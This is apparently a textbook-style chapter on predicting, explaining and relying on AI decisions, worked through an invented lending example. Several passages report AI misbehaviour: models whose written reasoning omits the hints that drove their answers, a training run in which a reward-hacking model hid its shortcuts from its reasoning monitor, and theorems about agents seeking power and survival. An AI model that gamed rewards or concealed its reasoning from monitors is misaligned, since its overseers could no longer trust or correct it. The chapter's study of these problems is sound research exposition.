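Program A: 1,000 − 10,000p

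Program B: 1,000 − 20,000 × (p / 2) = 1,000 − 10,000p

The two results are always equal, so the programs make the same decision on any file the lender tries. Suppose the lender then buys accurate risk estimates from a credit bureau and has both programs use them. Program A still lends up to a risk of 10%, but Program B's cut-off falls to 5%, so it refuses an applicant with a 7% risk whom it would previously have approved.

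Both programs choose the best option by their own figures. Prediction is harder when an observer can't assume that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits, because for each one some planner would produce exactly those actions. Program A's decisions could come from an agent that wants profit and pursues it well, one that wants losses and always picks the worst way to get them, or one that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

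Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not generally favour the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation that the agent wants nothing and just follows a given rule is among the shortest, because it contains little beyond the behaviour. The reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. Their argument requires a reasonable programming language. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable, but only an odd choice of language would favour the sensible explanation.

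People still predict each other fairly well, because they share assumptions about what humans want and which mistakes they make. Researchers who fit utilities to a model's choices also assume that the model usually picks what it prefers. Developers have further evidence about a machine, such as its code and the objective they trained it on. Prediction is therefore still possible despite the result, but it requires more than behaviour alone.

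### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer much more information. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility, that the observer can measure that utility, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of each option in the environment where it trained. The observer doesn't know how the AI expects the world to respond when something changes.

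In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a set level. The patients fall into five equally large groups that nobody can tell apart. Each cell below shows first whether a group does well on treatment 0, then whether it does well on treatment 1.

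| Group | Already at the set level? | Without the second drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | No | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | No | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | No | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

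Both internal models match all the data from patients who don't take the drug. They differ only for groups 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed at the set level. Without the drug, an AI with either model chooses treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with the first model still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with the second switches to treatment 0.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. The best case assumes that every patient not yet seen at the set level would do well, and the worst case that they would all do badly. In this example, 40% of patients were already at the set level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1's worst case is therefore 40%, while treatment 0's best case is 20% plus the unobserved 60%, or 80%, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The reverse comparison doesn't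 rule out treatment 1 either.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever a decision fails this test, some internal model fits all the observations and would lead the agent to prefer that decision to the alternative. The observer would need a larger share of patients who naturally have the right blood pressure. If they made up 90% of the total and the treatments worked as well for them as before, treatment 1's worst case would be 90% and treatment 0's best case 55%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. With the same success rates among these patients, their share has to be above two-thirds to rule it out.

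Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the original example, treatment 1's worst case is 40 percentage points below treatment 0's best case. The gap grows to about 55 points if the AI's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong. It is 64 points if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the measure shows success. The observer cannot rule out any decision if they know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, or if the AI learns that blood pressure will behave differently but doesn't learn how.

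Under a common test of fairness, a loan decision is fair if the applicant would have had the same outcome had she belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no one can tell from an AI's behaviour alone whether its model of the world implies that its decisions are fair in this sense, or even close to fair. An auditor can still compare approval and default rates between groups, but can't learn from them what the AI expects would happen if someone's group were different.

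### Predictions from rationality alone

Some researchers think we can predict that a capable, rational AI will seek money, information and its own continued existence even when nobody knows its goal, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this argument can be proved. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he represents ignorance of its goal by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out only agents that care about nothing.

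In the simplest of his four definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something else besides. Suppose the invented lending program could choose between two sets of permissions. One lets it lend or refuse, and the other also lets it refer a case to an officer. If each of the three results is equally likely to be the one the program values most, then a third of the time it will value referral most and choose the larger set. Otherwise the two sets are equally good and it picks at random, so it chooses the larger set two-thirds of the time overall.

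A stricter definition requires the better position to improve the agent's prospects whatever outcome it pursues, as extra money or computing power might. An agent then chooses that position almost regardless of its goal. Survival usually counts as an increase in power too, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the more likely choice in every case. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice and leave the others at 50% each. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An agent that is satisfied with any outcome but one values these positions at 1 and 0.8, so it chooses the first. An agent that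 wants only one outcome values them at 0.5 and 0.6, so it chooses the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing whether the agent is easy or hard to please, which can't be inferred from its rationality alone.

Tarsney was responding to philosophers who doubt the whole argument. Gallow accepts that some goals are useful to nearly every agent but doesn't think power is one of them. He also objects that if "power" means the ability to get what one wants, the claim that it is useful is true by definition and uninteresting. Thorstad examined earlier theorems about power-seeking and argued that they give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that those theorems depend on narrow assumptions about goals and environments. He thinks his results predict little about an AI that has strong rivals and would have to sacrifice a lot to seek power. They predict more about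 an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, and developers try to make sure they aren't. He is also sceptical of the claim that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility. His theorems are therefore of very little use for predicting whom the lender's program would approve. They do give the lender a reason to check whether an AI agent tries to acquire permissions or money that its task doesn't require.

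### Errors that differ from run to run

So far, the agent would do the same thing if it met the same situation twice. Language models often don't, because they generate text partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They run the same model on the same question many times and split its error into bias² and variance, as in the example of the electricians. Here, variance measures how much the answers differ between runs, not between samples of data. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

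error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 12%, and three invented models each alternate between two estimates:

| Model | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% and 6% | 49 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
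| Y | 5% and 19% | 0 | 49 | 49 | 1 |
| Z | 11% and 13% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 10%, model X wrongly approves the loan every time and model Y approves it half the time. Model Z correctly refuses it every time, although its error-incoherence is as high as model Y's. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their size.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one above.

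The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The pattern also appeared within single questions, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. Runs with more reasoning than usual for a question were less consistent in their errors than shorter runs, though about equally accurate. Allowing more reasoning through the developers' settings slightly reduced the share of error from variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

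Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". He argues that an extremely capable AI with tiny errors could score as high on incoherence as model Z, so the score doesn't show whether an AI would pursue a goal effectively. He also thinks the results on model size lean against the conclusion. For example, larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 were more consistent on four of five groups of questions.

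Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. He maintained that the effect of length is "extremely robust" and that size doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. The researchers also renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

The length effect is better established than its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. Cause and effect could also run the other way. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of 914 failed software repairs, found that 63.7% of the longest runs ended in a breakdown of this general kind, compared with 21.7% of the shortest, but some agents probably ran longer because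 they were already struggling.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a more serious problem with the incoherence measure used for multiple-choice questions. When a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts all its error on that question as variance. A model that is right in 99 of 100 runs scores about 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in 99 of 100 scores about 0.01. The score can rise just because a model starts getting questions right. By this measure, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less coherent than the smallest, but on four alternative measures incoherence fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family tested. These results seriously weaken the case that larger models fail less coherently. A lender can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign, whatever its cause.

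Newer models have been tested with different measures, and some of the results show the opposite kind of failure. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) had four models attempt 50 software repairs each, five times per repair. OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five attempts failed the tests. On almost every task, a model succeeded either in all five runs or in none. Mehta concludes that the agents misread the problem in the same way each time, because the failed repairs resembled each other more than repairs to different bugs did. This is weak support, since any two attempts at the same bug would share some code. The pattern of passes and failures is better evidence that many of these errors weren't random.

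### Testing for new circumstances

The medical example shows why waiting for unusual cases to arise can mislead a tester. Suppose the invented lender plans to require a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, for every loan. Applicants who already have guarantors may come from richer families, so the model's decisions about them may not show how it would treat other applicants who add one. The lender can instead add guarantors to copies of randomly chosen files and see what the model decides. To learn whether those decisions are good, it would also need a trial with real loans.

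Mehta intervened in this way by correcting each bug before the agent started but still giving it the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, yet all four models edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. An ordinary test could not have revealed this, because every bug in it is real. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the conditions in other ways, by rewording instructions, reordering data fields and making tools fail. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

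Testers also need to repeat each test. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that evaluations based on a single run changed the ranking of four models 29.3% of the time. Five runs are enough to expose model Y's swings but will usually miss a rare failure. If a model makes a serious mistake at random in 2% of runs, five runs will miss it 90% of the time, and a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone also has to check the answers, because repetition alone can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, and a model that always fails gets a perfect score on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

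Knowing which kind of error a model makes helps the lender choose a remedy. Averaging several runs would bring model Y close to the correct 12%, but model X would stay near 5% however many runs the lender averaged. The lender also has to do the averaging before the agent pays out a loan.

Evidence about a system's internal model can settle questions that its past decisions leave open. The lender could have told programs A and B apart by reading their code, which contains the figures 9,000 and 19,000. A language model has no such line of code. The lender could ask it what would happen to default rates if every loan had a guarantor, but the model may not use its stated forecast when it decides. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of which factors an AI treats as causes can narrow the range of decisions it might make. They see their results as a reason to design AI systems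 with world models that people can inspect, or to find ways of inferring the models that existing systems use.

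## Explaining a decision and checking the explanation

If people can read a program's figures, they can also work out why it refused a particular person. The invented lending program, with its original values, refuses an applicant with a 12% risk of default because lending to her has an expected loss of 200. The lender can also calculate how far each figure would have to move, with the others fixed, before the program approved her:

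| Figure | Value the program used | The program would lend if it were |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 12% | below 10% |
| Loss on a default | 9,000 | below about 7,333 |
| Gain on repayment | 1,000 | above about 1,227 |
| Value of refusing | 0 | below −200 |

This calculation is called a sensitivity analysis. It explains the decision faithfully because the program does compare these numbers and would have lent if one of them had crossed its limit. Anyone who disputes the 12% or the 9,000 can also see how wrong the figure would have to be to change the decision.

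Changing one figure at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision. Lowering the risk to 11% still leaves an expected loss of 100, and lowering the loss on a default to 8,000 leaves an expected loss of 80. Both changes together produce an expected gain of 10, so the program lends. A guarantor could make both changes, but an applicant who saw only the table wouldn't know that.

The table also doesn't show where the 12% came from. If a learned model estimated it from her file, the lender has to explain that model too.

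### Attributions and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. Suppose the lender's model looks at only two facts, debts and time in the current job, and estimates these risks:

| | Long time in job | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 4% | 7% |
| High debts | 6% | 12% |

The applicant has high debts and a new job. Her risk is 12%, compared with 4% for someone who has neither, but the share of the 8-point difference due to her debts depends on the order in which the two factors are added. High debts add 2 points if they are added first and 5 if they are added second. A common solution is to average over every order, which gives 3.5 points to her debts and 4.5 to her job. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation.

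The result depends on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with someone who has high debts and a long-held job, her new job accounts for all 6 points of the difference and her debts for none. Neither version is wrong, so an attribution means little unless the lender also states the comparison it used. Attributions are also a poor guide to what she should change. Subtracting the 3.5 points for her debts suggests that paying them off would bring her risk to 8.5%, but the model's estimate would be 7%.

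A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by describing a change that would have reversed the decision. But there may be several such changes. This applicant would get the loan if she had low debts or if she had been in her job for longer. If a fuller version of the model would also approve her if she lived in another postcode, the lender could truthfully tell her about the job and never mention the postcode.

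To choose the smallest change, someone has to decide whether another year in a job is a bigger change than 3,000 less debt. The answer may differ between a permanent employee and someone on a temporary contract. A counterfactual describes the model rather than the applicant's finances. If she repaid her debts with an unrecorded loan from her brother, the model would approve her even though she owed as much as before.

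### Readable models instead of explained ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Suppose the lender summarises an opaque model with a few simple rules, which match its decisions for 95 of every 100 applicants. The summary is wrong about the other five decisions. It may also give the wrong reasons for the 95 it matches, since a rule about income can match the decisions of a model that uses postcode if income and postcode are correlated. If the summary matched every decision, the lender could use it in place of the model.

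For data whose columns have a clear meaning, as in most loan files, Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The earlier comparison in which simple rules slightly outperformed ordinary regression gives her some support, although better-tuned models outperformed both. The lender can measure any lost earnings on its own data. If an opaque model earned 6 more per application than a readable one, the lender would give up 60,000 on 10,000 applications by choosing the readable model, and could weigh that against the mistakes its staff would catch by reading the rules. Staff would catch few mistakes by reading a decision tree with 400 branches, however simple each branch was.

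The objection is stronger for language models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attempts to make these models easier to understand by removing most of their internal connections. The resulting models perform worse than ordinary models of the same size, and would currently have to be impractically large to perform as well. A lender could limit the problem by using a language model only to extract facts from documents and making the decision with a readable formula. Its staff could then check each fact against the document it came from.

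### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

A language model that makes the decision itself can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which looks like an explanation of the decision. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and estimated that 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of how a model reached its answer. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

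A model's written reasoning is likely to affect its decision when the problem is hard. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input to the next step. On an easy problem, it may not need the notes, so they may have no effect on its answer. A capable model could probably assess routine loan files without notes, so its written reasoning about them deserves less trust.

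Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, which a refusal can illustrate:

- Causal relevance: altering a step, such as "her income is too low", would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the refusal follows from the reasoning, not from something else that the reasoning was written to fit.
- Completeness: the text includes every factor that made an important difference.
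- Soundness: the steps are good reasoning by the standards of the field.

They treat all four as necessary, but also acknowledge that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Soundness is therefore better understood as a test of the reasoning than of the explanation's faithfulness.

Researchers most commonly test whether an explanation is complete by asking a question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In an early version from 2023 (described by Barez and colleagues), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern but gave detailed arguments for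 the wrong answers.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. When hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an explanation's length and detail don't show that it is faithful.

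*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a lender that saved only the final answers would lose much of the evidence.

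These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A high score shows only that the model mentions planted hints, not that the rest of its reasoning had any effect.

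The rates do show how little the lender can conclude when an explanation doesn't mention a factor. Suppose applicants' postcodes influence 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the explanation mentions postcode in 40% of those cases and in no others. Postcode then influenced 60 of the 960 decisions whose explanations don't mention it, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance of influence only from 10% to 6.3%. If explanations mentioned postcode in 90% of the cases where it had an influence, the chance would fall to 1.1%. A mention of postcode still gives the lender a reason to investigate.

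### Changing the reasoning and looking inside

Another way to test written reasoning is to edit it. If a researcher deletes a step or inserts a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12". The model could have remembered the answer or reached it another way. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which corrupting steps after about the first 70 to 85% of the reasoning no longer affected the answer.

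A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that it disrupts the model even if the original step was unimportant. *RFEval* (2026) therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if substituting different reasoning changes what follows and the whole output still forms a consistent argument. Passing one test of faithfulness doesn't guarantee passing another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on others.

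Some unfaithful reasoning can be seen in the model's written reasoning. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. Other cases can be detected only by examining the model's internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, that activity included something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out part of what the model did.

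Tools for reading a model's internal activity don't yet provide a general check on its explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such tools helped an AI system predict, from transcripts of another model's behaviour, whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. They had previously helped researchers find quirks deliberately trained into a model, but such quirks are probably easier to spot.

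### How training can hide the reasons

A developer who penalises bad reasoning may make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

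Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from the model's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

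A lender that penalised its model for mentioning postcodes could get the same result. It would do better to test whether postcodes change the model's decisions and penalise the model when they do. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues suggest in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that training can also make reasoning more useful. They rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their answers. Three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor improved with this training, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor.

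Other developments may work against such efforts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Both abilities could make the text less revealing, and the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Hashim describes a press report that the design of OpenAI's Astra lets it do more computation before writing anything down. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean it still has to write out much of its reasoning.

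### Building moral reasons into an agent

A designer can build an agent that uses stated reasons to make its choices, instead of asking it for reasons afterwards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) develops a prototype of such an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers often add moral considerations by changing the reward, which mixes them with the agent's other goals. Dargasz instead handles moral considerations in a separate module.

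In her test case, a simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and anyone who falls into the water drowns unless the robot rescues them. The module contains rules that link facts to obligations. For example, if someone is in the water, the robot must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. A ranking determines which obligation comes first when the robot can't meet both.

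The module can then block a move that would push someone, or hand control to a separately trained network that carries out rescues. If no obligation applies, the robot continues with its delivery. If the robot ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about rescue, a "moral judge" tells it the reason for a rescue, and it adds the rule. In initial experiments, the prototype learned its obligations from this feedback and acted on them.

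An explanation such as "the robot stopped its delivery because someone was in the water" is therefore faithful by design, as long as the module works as intended. But it explains only the choice of obligation, not why the rescue network took a particular route. A real robot would also need a vision system to detect people in the water. If that system misclassified a log as a swimmer, the explanation would still give the robot's actual reason for stopping, even though nobody needed rescuing.

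The reasons can also be bad. Another program played the moral judge in the experiments, so they didn't test what happens when real people disagree or teach the wrong lesson. Dargasz also discusses how the method neglects consequences and their probabilities. If rescue ranks above not pushing, the robot will push one person off the bridge to save another, which she considers arguably sound. The ranking gives the same answer whether the rescue is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. An expected-utility calculation would distinguish the two cases, but someone would have to supply the probabilities and put a value on each life.

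### A procedure for checking an explanation

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when something changes. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to describe a function called "randomNum", whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names had misled the model, which predicts that neutral names would prevent the mistake. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

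In one experiment, researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model improved, but another model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. The experiment therefore found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. A lender should treat a model's account of itself as a hypothesis to test, just as it would treat an outsider's account.

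Suppose the lender's language model refuses an applicant in 27 of 30 runs and explains that she has been in her job for only eight months. The lender can check this as follows:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction. If her short time in the job caused the refusal, a longer time should make refusals much rarer.
2. Change only that fact in a copy of her file, and keep the file realistic. Three years in the job would be a poor test if the file also said she left school last year.
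3. Run the new file as many times as the original. If the model still refuses her in 25 of 30 runs, the explanation has failed, since so small a difference could easily be chance.
4. Change facts that the explanation left out, such as her postcode, her name or the order of the documents. If a different postcode cuts the refusals to 4 of 30, postcode is a much better explanation than her job.
5. Repeat the successful change on other applicants' files. This shows whether the lender has found a general pattern or a peculiarity of one file.

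Karvonen and colleagues spent only about 1 to 2 dollars on each full investigation, which included finding possible causes and testing them with edits. But some causes, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, can't be edited in or out as cleanly. Edits to files also can't be used to distinguish two systems that respond identically to every file, as programs A and B did before the lender bought better risk estimates.

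## Deciding how far people should rely on the system

A loan officer who knows why a program recommends refusing an applicant must still decide whether to accept the recommendation or follow her own judgement. The better choice depends on how often she and the program are each right, and on which applications.

Suppose, in another invented case, that the program makes the right choice on 80% of files and the officer on 70%. Their errors are independent, so the program is no more likely to be wrong on the files she gets wrong than on the others. Out of 100 files, the results would be:

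| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 56 | 24 |
| Program wrong | 14 | 6 |

The two disagree on 38 files. With only two options, they agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. If the lender always follows the program, it makes 80 right decisions. If the officer makes the final decision and sides with the program in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 75 right, which is the 56 files they both get right plus half of the 38. If she always knew which of them was right when they disagreed, she would get 94.

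Giving a competent officer the final decision can therefore make the results worse. She improves on the program only if she decides more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) correctly.

The figure of 94 also depends on the errors being independent. If the 70 files she gets right were all among the program's 80, she could not correct any of its errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes both limits in its model of human–AI teams: how strongly the two sets of errors overlap, and how well people can tell when they are right.

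### Relying too much and relying on the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the machine. Agreements don't count, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or had reached the same answer herself. The framework then compares four scores, which have these values for the officer who sides with the program half the time at random:

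| Score | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the program and always following the officer | 80 |
| Benchmark | The best choice in every disagreement, given the information available | 94 |
| Best score at her reliance level | The best she could do while still siding with the program in half of the disagreements | 89 |
| Actual score | What she achieves | 75 |

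To score 89, she would side with the program in 19 disagreements, and it would be right in all of them. She would follow her own judgement in the other 19 and be right in 14.

The gap between 94 and 89 is her reliance loss. She sides with the program in 50% of disagreements, when the ideal is 63%. The gap between 89 and 75 is her discrimination loss, which comes from accepting and rejecting advice on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues divide each gap by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 14 points here. This gives a reliance loss of 0.36 and a discrimination loss of 1.

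Urging this officer to rely more on the program would barely help. If she raised her reliance level to the ideal 63% but still chose the files at random, her score would rise only from 75 to about 76. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that researchers often equate reliance with decision quality. In this example, officers who side with the program in exactly half of the disagreements could score anywhere from 61 to 89.

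The benchmark would be 94 only if the files contained enough information to show who was right each time. Real files rarely do, and the true benchmark is hard to estimate. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues treated the data from each experiment as if it matched reality exactly, which sets the benchmark too high. They then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

They also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose the invented lender runs a trial and finds that 15% of applicants default when the program recommends refusal and the officer favors lending. At the lender's original values, these loans lose an average of 500 each, so the officer should follow the program's recommendation. But 85 out of every 100 of these applicants would have repaid. The usual definition would count those 85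 refusals as relying too much on the program, although the officer made the best available choice every time.

### Three experiments measured again

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual results in every condition. Even perfect use of the participants' own judgements would have added little to the AI's, so the experiment was badly suited to finding a benefit from combining the two. Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting the words behind its answer. Both groups lost about the same amount by relying on the AI too much or too little, but those who knew its accuracy were better at picking which advice to accept.

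Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. On questions from a law school admission test, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve performance. They suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The new analysis found that participants did over-rely on it, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

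In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance, although they were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. A lender also needs a record of its officers' first judgements to identify the disagreements and measure either kind of loss.

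The framework assumes that people choose between two recommendations. An officer who thinks the risk is 6%, gets an estimate of 12% from the program and settles on 9% has followed neither. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### When to pass a case to a person

The lender could let the program decide most files and send only some to an officer. A machine that is uncertain of its objective may defer on its own, but here the lender sets the rule. The program should send a file to the officer when the value of her decision, minus the cost of her time, is greater than the value of the program's best option.

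Let p be the applicant's risk of default, a the chance that the officer approves someone who would repay, b the chance that she approves someone who would default, and c the cost of her review. At the lender's original values:

EU(review) = (1 − p) × a × 1,000 − p × b × 9,000 − c

Suppose a review costs 50, and the officer approves 80% of good applicants and 30% of future defaulters. For an applicant with a 12% risk, a review is worth 704 − 324 − 50 = 330. Without a review, the program would refuse the loan and get 0, so it should pass the file to the officer. For an applicant with a 2% risk, a review is worth 680, but lending straight away is worth 800.

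The range of files worth passing on depends heavily on how good the officer is:

| Good applicants approved | Future defaulters approved | Risks at which a review is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.8% to 47% |
| 80% | 30% | 3.8% to 21% |
| 70% | 60% | 9.0% to 10.7% |

If the lender believes it has the second officer but has the third, it will send applicants with a 15% risk to her, expecting to gain 225 on each but losing 265. The lender should therefore measure a and b against real outcomes rather than rely on the officer's seniority or confidence. It should test her on the kind of file it plans to pass on, since files near the cut-off may be hard for her too, and give her the same amount of time she will have in practice.

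When officers are short of time, the lender should start with the files where a review adds most. A review by the second officer adds 330 at a 12% risk, 225 at 15% and 75 at 5%. Sending her the highest-risk files first would be a mistake, because the program can safely refuse those by itself.

The formula treats a and b as the same at every level of risk. If the officer tends to misjudge the same files as the program, she will catch fewer of its mistakes than her overall record suggests. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites advice from Rastogi and colleagues to identify where a gain from adding a person would come from, such as different information, rather than assume there will be one. For example, an officer can learn something that isn't in the file by phoning an applicant's employer instead of only rereading the file.

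### Do people and machines do better together?

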